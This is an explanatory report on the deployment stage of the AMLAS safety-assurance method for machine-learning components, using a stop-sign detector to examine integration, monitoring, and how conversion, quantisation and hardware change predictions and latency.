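# Assuring the deployment and in-service monitoring of machine-learning components: the final stage of AMLAS

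## Why is a verified model not yet a safe component?

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for showing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its job inside a larger system, such as a car or a hospital's diagnostic service. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Much the same group presented a revised version in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which also lists early uses, including a system that recommends sepsis treatment, an emergency brake for pedestrians and a wildfire alert. The first five of the six AMLAS stages lead up to a trained and verified model. The last, model deployment, covers putting that model into a system that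 can hurt people.

### Models, components and systems

An ML model is a trained function. In supervised learning, the kind that AMLAS mainly addresses, developers collect examples that pair an input with its correct label. They assume that an unknown function *f* produced the labels and search for a function *h* that approximates it, including on inputs outside the training set. An ML component is the model and the hardware and software that run it. The system includes the component and everything around it, such as a car's cameras, decision-making software and brakes.

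A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car entering a junction at speed when it should have stopped. A model on its own has errors rather than hazards, and an error affects safety only through what the rest of the system does with it. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is a smaller problem than misreading it as 70, though a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

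Safety engineers therefore start from the system. A system safety requirement specifies what the whole system must do or avoid to keep a hazard's risk acceptable. The engineers allocate part of that requirement to the component, and developers translate this part into ML safety requirements, which are measurable targets for the model's performance and robustness. Robustness is how well the model performs on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment, so the argument must be reviewed if either changes.

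AMLAS safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that began at York in the early 1990s. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a rectangle holds a goal (G), which is a claim, and a parallelogram holds a strategy (S), the reasoning that connects a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution (Sn), which points to evidence such as a test report. A rounded box gives context (C), such as a description of the operating environment, and ovals hold assumptions (A) and justifications (J). AMLAS numbers these labels by stage, so G6.1 is the first goal of Stage 6, the claim that deploying the component in the system satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The Working Group points out that drawing a claim does not make it true.

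### The running example: a stop-sign detector

Paterson and colleagues explain the method using a hypothetical self-driving car that must obey stop signs. A camera sends video frames to an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and labels its class. The detections update a database of nearby objects, which a decision component uses to control the car. If the detector misses a stop sign, the database has no entry for it, and the car enters the junction without braking.

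Engineers first ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They use the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to convert this figure into an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera supplies many frames of each sign, they can then work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. They also need a detection distance, which depends on the assumed top speed and on braking in bad road conditions. From these figures, they derive three requirements on the component (SR) and, from those, two on the model (MLR).

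| Label | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Component | In 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of a stop sign on the planned path, detect the sign and place it correctly |
| SR2 | Component | In each frame, keep the probability of reporting a non-existent stop sign on the route below 1% |
| SR3 | Component | Locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| MLR1 | Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs |
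| MLR2 | Model | Meet MLR1 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |

Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit. Fit means intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.

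This translation can lose information. Box overlap is measured in images rather than in metres on the road, so developers have to work back to road distances to show that a score of 0.90 is enough to meet SR3. One score also covers several kinds of error. Two detectors could both reach 0.90, one missing more signs and the other raising more false alarms, and the car would not be equally safe with each. Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that relying too heavily on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways.

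The component requirements are not sufficient alone either. At 30 frames a second, a detector that only just met SR2 would report a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. The car is safe only if the decision component ignores these false detections, for example by taking a majority vote over several frames, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest for pedestrian detection. Voting works well when errors are random, but badly when the same billboard causes false detections in ten frames in a row. The car's safety therefore depends partly on software that a test of the detector alone does not cover.

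### What the first five stages settle

The six stages run roughly in this order, though a bad result at any point can send developers back to an earlier one:

1. In scoping, engineers describe the system and its environment and allocate safety requirements to the component.
2. In requirements assurance, developers turn these into ML safety requirements and check the translation through expert review or simulation.
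3. In data management, they specify, collect and check separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. In model learning, they train candidate models, test them on the internal data, choose one and log their reasons.
5. In verification, independent testers try the chosen model on data that the developers have not seen and, where feasible, add mathematical proof.
6. In deployment, engineers put the model on its hardware and into the system, and try to show that the allocated safety requirements still hold there.

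The verification data are deliberately hard. For the stop-sign detector, they include combinations that also trouble human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Passing Stage 5 therefore supports the fairly strong claim that the model meets MLR1 and MLR2 on difficult images not used in its development.

The claim has conditions, several of which appear in the argument diagrams. Assumption A1.1 is that the system-level safety work identified the right requirements. Claim G5.6 is that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the platform that will run the model, and G5.8 is a similar claim about the mathematical model behind any formal proof. Hawkins and colleagues include both claims in their argument pattern but develop neither. That is understandable, since a team verifying a model may not yet have the target hardware, but somebody has to supply the evidence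 later. Because speed depends on the hardware, the guidance leaves requirements with real-time targets entirely to tests of the integrated component.

Proof does not remove these conditions. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods could not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. Existing proofs usually concern an ideal network that computes with full precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such a proof may not hold for the network as a particular device computes it.

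### How the detector could pass and still fail

Suppose the stop-sign detector has passed every check so far. The car's computer matches the engineers' specification, but it needs a lighter software library than the developers used, such as TensorFlow Lite instead of TensorFlow (an example from Paterson and colleagues). The conversion stores the model's weights as less precise numbers (quantisation), and the converted model may perform worse.

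Converting a verified model for deployment can make it worse, and it is hard to predict by how much. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted public models with four toolchains and compared every decision with the original model's. All 34 strict full-precision conversions reproduced every decision. However, 8-bit conversion with LiteRT, the current name of TensorFlow Lite, lowered one small image network's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, which an accuracy check would catch. On a larger network, ResNet-50, it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point but altered 2.4% of the decisions. Accuracy hides such changes because new errors and accidental corrections nearly cancel out.

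*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) reports a bigger difference for another network, ResNet-152, which scored 76.6% under one runtime and 72.0% under two others. Rane found that full-precision conversions were exact, so the change of library alone probably does not explain that gap; numerical settings, weights or image preparation may also have differed. All these figures come from classifiers, so they do not predict how a stop-sign detector would perform. But they are reason enough not to treat an mAP measured in TensorFlow as evidence about the TensorFlow Lite build until it is measured again on the device.

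Fog can defeat the detector without any change to the software. For this part of MLR2 the worked example relies on a verification tool by Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, who represent haze by mixing every pixel with a fog colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original pixel, C is the fog colour, and ε runs from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (nothing but fog). The tool repeatedly halves an interval of ε to narrow down a level at which the model's answer becomes wrong. On German speed-limit signs, the network with the highest accuracy on clear images (98.8%) was less accurate than a similar one once ε passed about 0.7.

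The stop-sign example uses an illustrative curve, not measured data, in which the detector drops below the required mAP when ε exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues reason that if normal operation never brings more fog than that, the developers may argue that the model is robust enough. But whether that condition holds depends on the weather, so no test of the detector can support it. It is also hard to relate ε to visibility in metres, because the formula spreads fog evenly over the image, whereas real fog hides a distant sign more than a near one. MLR2 grades fog only as none, low, medium or high, so somebody has to justify the value of ε that stands for "high". If the car later meets denser fog than this, it will be running a verified model in conditions that the verification never covered. Unless an onboard system detects the fog, the car will keep driving as before.

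A correct detection can also arrive too late. SR1 ignores this delay, because it counts a frame as correct however long the computer took to process it. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and braking at a steady 4 metres per second squared needs v²/2a = 625/8, or about 78 metres, to stop. A detection at 80 metres therefore leaves less than 2 metres to spare, which the car covers in about 75 milliseconds.

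That is not much time for the kind of computer such a car might carry. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) ran traffic-sign recognition on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small low-power computer, and reached only 13.25 frames a second when they processed every frame. At that rate one frame takes about 75 milliseconds, so the margin runs out before a second frame is ready, and the decision component may need several. Busy scenes are slower still, since each sign region took roughly 20 milliseconds to classify. Running the detector on only some of the frames and tracking signs in between sustained about 16 frames a second on a 55-minute drive, but a sign that appears just after a sampled frame has to wait for the next one to be detected.

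The same experiments cast doubt on scores from still images in general. Three existing recognition systems lost 20 to 30 percentage points of mAP when Mishra and colleagues tested them on continuous video instead of separate images. In video, motion blur, changing light and partly hidden signs disturb the picture from frame to frame. This drop in accuracy comes from one benchmark, but a verification set of still images would not reveal it.

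Hawkins and colleagues want the worst-case execution time of a vehicle control loop to stay within its limit in every test scenario. They also warn that fetching sensor data over an external network can delay the component's output unacceptably. Checking execution time and network delay requires the real hardware and connections.

A good test could expose the altered library or the slow computer before the car carries a passenger, but the fog might not appear for years. Stage 6 therefore has to check whether the system safety requirements hold once the component is in the vehicle and whether they continue to hold over time.

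## What does the stage require, and how did it change between 2021 and 2025?

AMLAS has two published accounts of its deployment stage, and both developed from an earlier outline. In 2020, a year before the first guidance, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues' *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* presented a system-level argument with four supporting claims. One was that the model meets its safety requirements. The other three were about deployment, and stated that integrating the component, monitoring it in operation and managing its updates would each keep the component's contribution to the system's safety acceptable.

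Picardi and colleagues considered deployment crucial to a complete safety case but in need of further research, and they did not break down the three claims. They did list what to monitor: the model's inputs, outputs and internal workings, and the environment, so that engineers can check their assumptions about it. They also expected developers to update models after release, and wanted evidence that no update introduces a hazardous error. The argument still covers integration and monitoring, but it stopped covering updates in 2021. Developers now repeat the whole stage each time they update the component.

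### The three activities of 2021

AMLAS gives every document a letter code. Activity 15, integrating the model, uses the system safety requirements (A), the descriptions of the environment (B) and the system (C), and the model itself (V). Engineers put the model on its computing hardware, build that hardware into a subsystem and then the final system, and connect the model's inputs and outputs. The stop-sign detector, for example, runs on the car's computer and is connected to the camera and the object database.

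Most of the instructions concern what could go wrong after deployment. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to check that the hardware suits the model, since a computer that is too weak may force developers to build a different model. Engineers must also arrange to monitor the key assumptions made during development throughout the system's operation, and to reduce the risk if one no longer holds. In one example, developers assume that a car will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

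The main record from this activity is the erroneous behaviour log (DD). Engineers use the results of internal testing and verification to predict the model's wrong outputs, and log them to decide how the system should respond. They also log erroneous inputs, which may come from noise in other components, a complicated environment or a deliberate attack. Once the system is running, it monitors the model's outputs and internal states, and any errors it finds go into the same log. For the stop-sign detector, an entry might predict that a passing lorry will hide a sign for several frames. Hawkins and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which another object briefly hides a pedestrian. Because people do not vanish, the system can ignore a few frames in which the model misses a pedestrian it detected earlier.

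Activity 16 tests the integration. Its inputs are the integrated system, the system safety requirements and a set of operational scenarios (EE), such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. Testers run the system through the scenarios in simulation, on real hardware or both, compare its behaviour with the requirements, and record the integration testing results (FF). No activity in the stage produces the scenarios, so they presumably must come from the team responsible for the wider system.

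In Activity 17, engineers write the deployment argument (HH) by filling in an argument pattern (GG), a template with blanks in curly brackets, with details of their system. The 2021 text mistakenly describes the verification argument here. It lists the Stage 5 pattern, log, results and data as inputs and the Stage 5 argument as the output, apparently a leftover from Activity 14. The intention is clear enough from the stage's own lists of inputs and outputs, but a team that followed the description literally would repeat its verification argument and never write a deployment argument.

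### The 2021 argument, claim by claim

The 2021 pattern splits the top claim, G6.1, into one claim about integration (G6.2) and another about operation (G6.3).

| Claim | Content | Support in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| G6.1 | Deploying the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it | G6.2 and G6.3 |
| G6.2 | The integrated system satisfies them in all defined operating scenarios | G6.4 and G6.5, with a rationale for the choice of scenarios |
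| G6.4 | Integration test results show this | Test results, as context |
| G6.5 | Simulations represent the operational system well enough | None |
| G6.3 | The system satisfies the requirements throughout operation | G6.6 and G6.7 |
| G6.6 | The system's design ensures this | G6.8 and G6.9, with a rationale for the list of erroneous behaviour |
| G6.8 | The design includes enough monitoring of erroneous inputs, erroneous outputs and assumptions | None |
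| G6.9 | The system responds acceptably when any of these goes wrong | None |
| G6.7 | The component's actual performance in operation satisfies the requirements | None |

The 2021 diagram has no solutions, which are the GSN elements that point to evidence. Even the integration test results are labelled as context (C6.2). This hardly matters for G6.4, because Hawkins and colleagues treat the results as evidence in the accompanying text. The gap is bigger for the claims about operation, because the stage produces no document that could support them. For G6.9, they ask for evidence that the response is safe enough and suggest redundancy or a degraded mode of operation, but do not specify what that evidence should be. For G6.7, they acknowledge that a complete safety case would need further argument and evidence, and refer readers to York's online body of knowledge.

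Users are supposed to fill the gaps in a template, but claim G6.7 is harder to complete than most because nobody can observe a component in service before its release. When a manufacturer decides whether to release the car, the only evidence for it comes from trials and from shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside an established one that stays in control.

G6.8 is also very demanding. According to the explanatory text, the monitoring has to catch any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. So if the stop-sign detector misses a sign, some other part of the car has to notice it.

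### What two healthcare companies made of it

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct outside comment on the 2021 stage. The reviewers worked at NHS Digital (which then ran national IT for the health service in England), the University of York and two companies. They wrote questions about each AMLAS stage, tied where possible to quotations from the guidance, and put them to two manufacturers in separate online workshops, three of an hour each. One manufacturer's model acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other's identifies the patients most likely to need unplanned care, whom the company's staff then coach. The reviewers sorted the replies into agreements with AMLAS, differences from it and gaps in it, but did no formal coding because they had only two sets of answers.

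Both companies accepted that a model has to be tested again within a hospital's own hardware, software and clinical pathway. The mammogram company deploys a frozen model and monitors it, and a multidisciplinary team must approve any change that affects the safety requirements of the wider system. At each new site, the company also runs the model on local data and recalibrates it if necessary. Under the 2021 guidance, this recalibration would count as an update, and the company would have to repeat Stage 6. The other company wanted developers to first ask why they were changing the model, and to record how each change affected the output.

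The companies complained about the logs, which they thought software should mostly fill in. Laher and colleagues also found that AMLAS leaves safe deployment largely to the manufacturer, although a hospital that installs someone else's product shares the responsibility. The mammogram company had already asked hospitals to complete the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software, while it followed the matching standard for manufacturers. The reviewers' most serious criticism was that Stage 6 does not cover routine monitoring and modification in enough detail, and they recommended additional stages for both.

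This is modest evidence about whether the stage works. The companies commented on the guidance but did not apply Stage 6 to a product during the review. The reviewers were not independent, because one of them, Ibrahim Habli, had helped to write AMLAS, and the York programme behind AMLAS funded the work. These ties probably make the criticism of monitoring more credible, since the reviewers had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in AMLAS. The English health service has since issued *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, for use alongside AMLAS.

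### The four activities of 2025

Paterson and colleagues still expect engineers to connect the model to its sensors and the rest of the system, but no longer as a separate activity. Activity 15 is now to capture the deployment assumptions. Engineers use the system description to list the conditions on which the model's safety depends in a deployment assumptions log (DD). The entries cover the hardware, the surrounding system (including its sensors) and the software libraries. Engineers also record what inputs they expect the model to receive and how they will detect use of the component outside its safe scope. For the stop-sign detector, they might record the computer, the TensorFlow version, the camera and the assumption that fog will never exceed ε = 0.5.

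In Activity 16, engineers validate the deployment platform. They compare its specification (EE) with the log and write a deployment validation report (FF). If something differs, such as the version of a library, they have to show that the system still satisfies its safety requirements.

Activity 17 is again to test the integration, but engineers first write a test plan (GG) with the tests, the expected outcomes and the reasons these tests are enough. They then run the tests and record the results (HH). In Activity 18 they fill in the argument pattern (II) to produce the deployment argument (JJ).

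Integration testing covers less than it did in 2021, when testers ran the whole system through operational scenarios. The 2025 tests are meant to check that the platform does not make the model perform worse, and in the worked example the team reruns the verification tests on the car's computer. That should reveal any accuracy lost in converting to the lighter library, but it would not test the decision component, which has to ignore the detector's occasional phantom signs. Paterson and colleagues leave system-level testing to other guidance, and their process diagram for the stage no longer includes the operational scenarios or the system safety requirements. The argument is still about those requirements, so a team needs separate tests of the whole car to show that it stops at the junction.

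Five of the letter codes now refer to different documents.

| Document | Letters in 2021 | Letters in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous behaviour log | DD | None |
| Deployment assumptions log | None | DD |
| Operational scenarios | EE | None |
| Deployment platform specification | None | EE |
| Deployment validation report | None | FF |
| Integration test plan | None | GG |
| Integration testing results | FF | HH |
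| Deployment argument pattern | GG | II |
| Deployment argument | HH | JJ |

A reference to "DD" in a safety case is therefore ambiguous unless the case states which version of AMLAS the team followed. An assessor who opens "HH" expecting a finished argument may find test results instead.

### The 2025 argument

The top claim is unchanged, but it now rests on three claims instead of two.

| Claim | Content | Support in the pattern |
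|---|---|---|
| G6.1 | Deploying the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it | G6.2, G6.3 and G6.4 |
| G6.2 | Differences between the assumed and actual hardware or software do not compromise those requirements | Deployment validation report |
| G6.3 | Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient | G6.5 and G6.6 |
| G6.5 | The testing is enough to ensure that the assumptions about the target system hold | Integration test plan |
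| G6.6 | The component passes the tests | Integration testing results |
| G6.4 | A through-life process will acceptably manage any violation of the assumptions during operation | None |

The claims about the platform and the tests now have proper solutions beneath them, which none of the 2021 claims had. G6.4, the only claim about operation, has no evidence, only the assumptions log attached as context. The worked example does not supply any evidence for it either, because it ends once the team has checked the library and rerun the tests.

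Paterson and colleagues discuss operation in the text, where they distinguish online monitoring, which checks the running component against its safety requirements, from offline monitoring, which looks for wider changes that might make those requirements unsuitable. They also suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log is weak evidence of completeness because engineers cannot tell from it whether anything is missing. If nobody thought of snow on the camera lens, the log has no entry for it and the engineers have no reason to build a monitor for it.

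### What the revision gained and lost

The assumptions log fills a gap in the 2021 stage. Hawkins and colleagues had also told engineers to record and monitor their assumptions, and both G6.8 and G6.9 mention them, but the stage's only log was for erroneous inputs, outputs and model states. An assumption such as "daylight only" didn't belong in that log, and could easily be overlooked in the documents of an earlier stage. With a single log of assumptions, engineers who replace the car's camera can look up every assumption that mentions it. The platform check also helps support a claim left open in Stage 5, that the test computer is representative of the one in the car.

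G6.4 also has the advantage over the old G6.7 of being a claim about a process, which a manufacturer can support before release. The evidence could include, for example, a monitoring plan, named staff and a rehearsal of what they would do if an assumption failed. This evidence does not show that the component performs safely in service, and the 2025 pattern has no later claim that it does.

The biggest loss concerns errors that occur while every assumption holds. SR1 allows the stop-sign detector to fail in 5% of frames. If several of those failures come in a row, the car may miss the sign even though the hardware, the library and the weather are all as expected. G6.4 does not cover this case, because no assumption has failed. In 2021, engineers had to predict such errors, record them in the erroneous behaviour log, and argue under G6.9 that the system would respond acceptably. Paterson and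 colleagues still want the wider system to have recovery mechanisms, such as switching to another component, for when monitoring shows that the model is not meeting its requirements. But the formal argument no longer includes the log or the claim about the system's response.

A team could avoid this by rewording the problem as an assumption, for instance that the decision component can tolerate five missed frames in a row. The log would then record the dependency, and testers could check the assumption. This works only if somebody has already thought about runs of missed frames, which is what the erroneous behaviour log was for.

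The 2021 pattern also had a place for engineers to justify their list of erroneous behaviours (J6.2). The 2025 pattern has no place to justify the list of assumptions, although its argument depends on that list even more heavily. The old log was also used to collect the errors that occur in service, and no 2025 document replaces it for that purpose.

The revision can be defended by arguing that responses to errors belong in the safety case for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with wider guidance, including York's own *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, now updated by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). The old response claim could reasonably move to SACE, which has activities for finding hazardous failures, planning how to mitigate them, and keeping a system safe when it leaves its intended operating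 conditions.

A team could complete both SACE and AMLAS without carrying out any safety activity once the system is in service. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues limit SACE to activities before deployment and put operational safety management outside its scope. SACE leaves machine-learning components to AMLAS, whose four deployment activities also end with a written argument. The healthcare reviewers had asked for extra stages on monitoring and modification, but the 2025 revision added only a claim. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring that keeps the requirements and evidence valid throughout the system's life among their unanswered questions, and plan to extend AMLAS to cover it.

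### The version York offers

York still appears to distribute the older form of the stage. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Download AMLAS* page has a single PDF and does not give its version number. The PDF is most likely version 1.1, which the University of York's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022) identifies as the guidance on the York site at that time. The Centre's main AMLAS page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, still provides a prototype Microsoft Visio tool from May 2022. Neither web page mentions the four-activity stage that Paterson and colleagues published in a journal. The 2026 edition of SACE also refers readers to the guidance on the York site and does not cite the journal paper.

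The tool largely restricts users to the version 1.1 process and arguments, which makes combining the two versions harder. Its progress bar could also mislead, because it is based on the number of complete documents, and a document counts as complete once the user links a file to it or edits its description. Since a claim such as G6.7 has no document of its own, the bar can reach 100% before anyone has evidence for the claim.

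A team working outside the tool can keep both logs under separate names. The assumptions log would list the conditions that have to hold, and the erroneous behaviour log would list the errors to expect even when those conditions hold. For the stop-sign detector, the fog limit would go in the assumptions log and the lorry that hides a sign would go in the erroneous behaviour log.

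## Does the model behave the same on the hardware that will run it?

Two machines can run the same network and compute slightly different results. The detector may therefore give different answers on the car's computer from those it gave in development, even if a platform check confirms that the car has the computer, library and camera that engineers listed in the assumptions log.

### Where the two machines differ

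Developers usually train a network on a server with graphics processors (GPUs), using 32-bit floating-point numbers (full precision). The car's computer is smaller and may contain a different type of processor, so engineers convert the model to run on lighter software, called a runtime library. A compiler may also merge or reorder the calculations to suit the chip.

The order of additions matters because a computer rounds after each floating-point operation, so a different order can change the last digits of the total. The effect is normally tiny, but some hardware gives different results when it repeats the same calculation. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI chips, one operation always produced the same output on NVIDIA hardware, but produced three different outputs on AMD hardware over 10,000 runs with identical inputs.

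Software settings and versions can also alter results. By default, NVIDIA's TensorRT library allows a shortened number format in builds that are nominally full precision. Rane found that this changed 9 of 7,854 decisions by MobileNetV3, a small image classifier. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) describes a developer whose model gave worse results after she converted it to TensorFlow Lite because of a fault in TensorFlow 1.10. Upgrading to 1.11 fixed it. The assumptions log therefore needs the exact versions of both the converter and the library in the car.

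Errors can also enter before the model runs. The detector requires images of a certain size, brightness range and colour order. If the camera software supplied colours as blue-green-red to a detector trained on red-green-blue, every red stop sign would arrive as a blue one. A different lens or image compression also changes the pixels, so the detector's output can differ even if every later calculation is exact.

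Rane warns that 8-bit LiteRT models can also return their outputs as whole-number codes, which other software may misread as ordinary numbers. The image classifier in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), for instance, uses codes from −128 to 127 for confidences from 0 to just under 1. Suppose the car should accept only detections with a confidence above 0.9, but its software compares the raw code with 0.9. It would then accept a code of 1, which stands for a confidence of about 0.5.

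### How 8-bit quantisation works

An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. Quantisation assigns each real number *r* to one of them, *q*, using a formula given in *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026):

q = clip(round(r/S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

The scale S is the distance between the values that neighbouring codes represent, and the zero point Z is the code for zero. Clipping keeps the result within range, here −128 to 127. The computer recovers an approximate value from the code q by calculating S(q − Z).

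Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1. The 256 codes have 255 gaps between them, so the step size S is 2/255, or about 0.0078. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, or about 0.0039. With Z = 0, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.3/S = 38.25, which rounds to 38, and the computer reads it back as 38S, or about 0.298.

One such error is harmless, but a network adds up many of them. When a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight, the errors could change the total by 3.9 if they all shift it in the same direction. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the typical shift is nearer 0.07. A single outlying weight of 10 would stretch the range to between −10 and 10, making the errors ten times as large for all the weights that share its scale.

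Full 8-bit conversion also quantises the values that pass between layers. Their range depends on the input, so the converter estimates it by running the model on a few hundred sample images, a step called calibration. The choice of images can affect the model's decisions. Rane built two 8-bit LiteRT versions of the classifier ResNet-50, calibrated with different sets of 256 images, and they disagreed on 1.6% of decisions. If the stop-sign team calibrated only with clear daytime images, headlight glare might produce values outside the estimated range, which the converted model would clip. The team should therefore use calibration images that cover the conditions in MLR2, and record which images it used.

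TensorFlow Lite can run full-precision models, which matched the originals in Rane's tests. Quantisation is therefore optional, although Paterson and colleagues treat it as a consequence of moving to the library. It cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter and often makes the model run faster. A team whose hardware is fast enough without quantisation can avoid this source of error.

### How often predictions change

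Several recent experiments separate the effect of the device from that of quantisation. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same ResNet-50 file, with the same quantisation scales, on different processors and compared the outputs for 1,000 images. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) includes a similar test of text classifiers on one GPU and one server CPU.

| Model | What changed | Predictions altered | Source |
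|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, full precision | Processor, in every pair tested | 0 of 1,000 | Shin |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | Raspberry Pi 5 to the CPU of a Jetson AGX Orin | 0 of 1,000 | Shin |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | Raspberry Pi 5 to an Intel Core i9 | 42 of 1,000 | Shin |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | The Jetson's CPU to its GPU | 39 of 1,000 | Shin |
| MobileNetV3 | Full-precision PyTorch to 8-bit LiteRT | 10.7% of 7,854 | Rane |
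| Microcontroller image classifier, 8-bit | Calculation routines, with the same TensorFlow Lite file | 6 of 300 | *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* |
| BERT text classifiers, full precision | GPU to CPU | 0 of 128 | *Same Text, Different Prediction* |

For 8-bit models, agreement between two devices depends on whether they use the same calculation routines, or kernels. The Raspberry Pi and the Jetson's CPU are different chips, but they share a kernel and agreed on every image. Different kernels add up the 8-bit products exactly, but then rescale and round the total differently. Two different computers that check each other in a car could therefore disagree on about 4% of images even when nothing is broken.

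The full-precision results are reassuring but not conclusive, because finding no change in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. At 30 frames a second, that could mean one changed result every 11 seconds. *ML-EXray* (2021) found that a converted full-precision model could lose 1–2% of its accuracy on mobile phones. Rane used desktop versions of the phone kernels, so his results do not rule out a similar loss on phones today.

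If the device and a faster machine run the same kernels, a team could confirm on a sample that their outputs match, then run the rest of a large verification set on the faster machine. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, an ordinary computer running the same reference kernels as the device reproduced all 120 output values that the device gave for twenty images. Confirming such a match would also help to support claim G5.6, that the test platform represents the operational one.

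Some failures are far larger. When Shin gave a quantised model to a Qualcomm accelerator, the chip's software ignored the supplied scales and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The model still compiled and ran without an error message. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is much safer because nobody can install a model that does not compile.

### What an average can hide

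Suppose that 200 of 10,000 verification images show a partly hidden stop sign in fog, and that conversion makes the detector miss 30 more of them. The detection rate in those conditions falls by 15 percentage points, but the overall rate falls by only 0.3.

Conversion errors tend to cluster in this way. Rane sorted images by margin, the gap between the original model's two highest class probabilities. For DeiT tiny, another image classifier, 8-bit LiteRT conversion changed 3.65% of decisions, and 84% of those changes were in the tenth of images with the smallest margins. About 31% of the decisions in that tenth changed. Images of distant or half-hidden signs are likely to have small margins. The pattern held only where conversion preserved overall accuracy. Otherwise, confident decisions changed too.

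Changes to individual predictions can also cancel out, leaving overall accuracy the same. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), converting a ResNet-50 model to 8-bit TensorFlow Lite changed 326 of its predictions on wildlife photographs but not its accuracy. When accuracy starts out high, even a small drop can be serious. In *SIDE* (2026), the accuracy of a model for detecting impersonated sensors fell from 99.98% to 98.21% with 8-bit weights, so its error rate rose about ninetyfold.

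Checking each class separately can show whether conversion has harmed some classes more than others. *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports such a check on a brain-tumour classifier converted to 16-bit TensorFlow Lite. Performance did not drop for any tumour type, and overall accuracy on 573 images rose by 0.17 percentage points, or one image. But rounding to 16 bits is much finer than rounding to 8, so this result is only weak evidence of how an 8-bit model would perform.

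This is why Paterson and colleagues have the stop-sign team rerun its verification tests on the car's computer. The rerun is most useful if the team reports each condition in MLR2 separately and compares the two models' outputs image by image. For a detector, this comparison has to include the boxes, because a box can move far enough to break SR3's 1.2-metre limit while its label stays the same.

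Rane also proposes a quick check that uses only the 200 images with the smallest margins. The 8-bit LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed its decision on 51 of them, compared with 10 of 200 random images. Across all the image classifiers, the check caught all 40 converted versions that altered at least 0.5% of decisions. It suits a routine library update, but it cannot replace the full rerun because it does not show whether the changes are dangerous.

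### How long an answer takes

Latency is the time between an input and its output. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so an extra 100 milliseconds of latency adds about 1.4 metres of travel before the car starts to brake. Worst-case execution time is the longest a calculation can take on given hardware. A safety argument needs this figure because an average does not show how long the slowest frames take.

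Tests alone cannot establish the model's longest running time, since a later run may be slower than any measured so far. Other programs compete for memory, and a hot processor may slow down. At the 20 milliseconds per sign that Mishra and colleagues measured, processing ten signs at a junction takes 200 milliseconds, during which the car travels 2.8 metres. Engineers therefore have to test crowded scenes on a warm computer with the car's other software running, and leave a margin above the longest time they measure.

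Quantisation can make the delay longer. Shin timed ResNet-50 on four CPUs:

| Processor | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A78AE (Jetson AGX Orin) | 38 ms | 18 ms |
| Cortex-A76 (Raspberry Pi 5) | 145 ms | 79 ms |
| Intel Core i9-10900K | 9 ms | 16 ms |
| Cortex-A53 (i.MX8M-Nano) | 680 ms | 1,123 ms |

The two slower results come from chips that lack a special instruction for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers. The Cortex-A53 took an extra 443 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 6 metres. Most of Shin's timings are medians from single runs, so they show whether quantisation speeds the model up or slows it down, but not the worst-case time.

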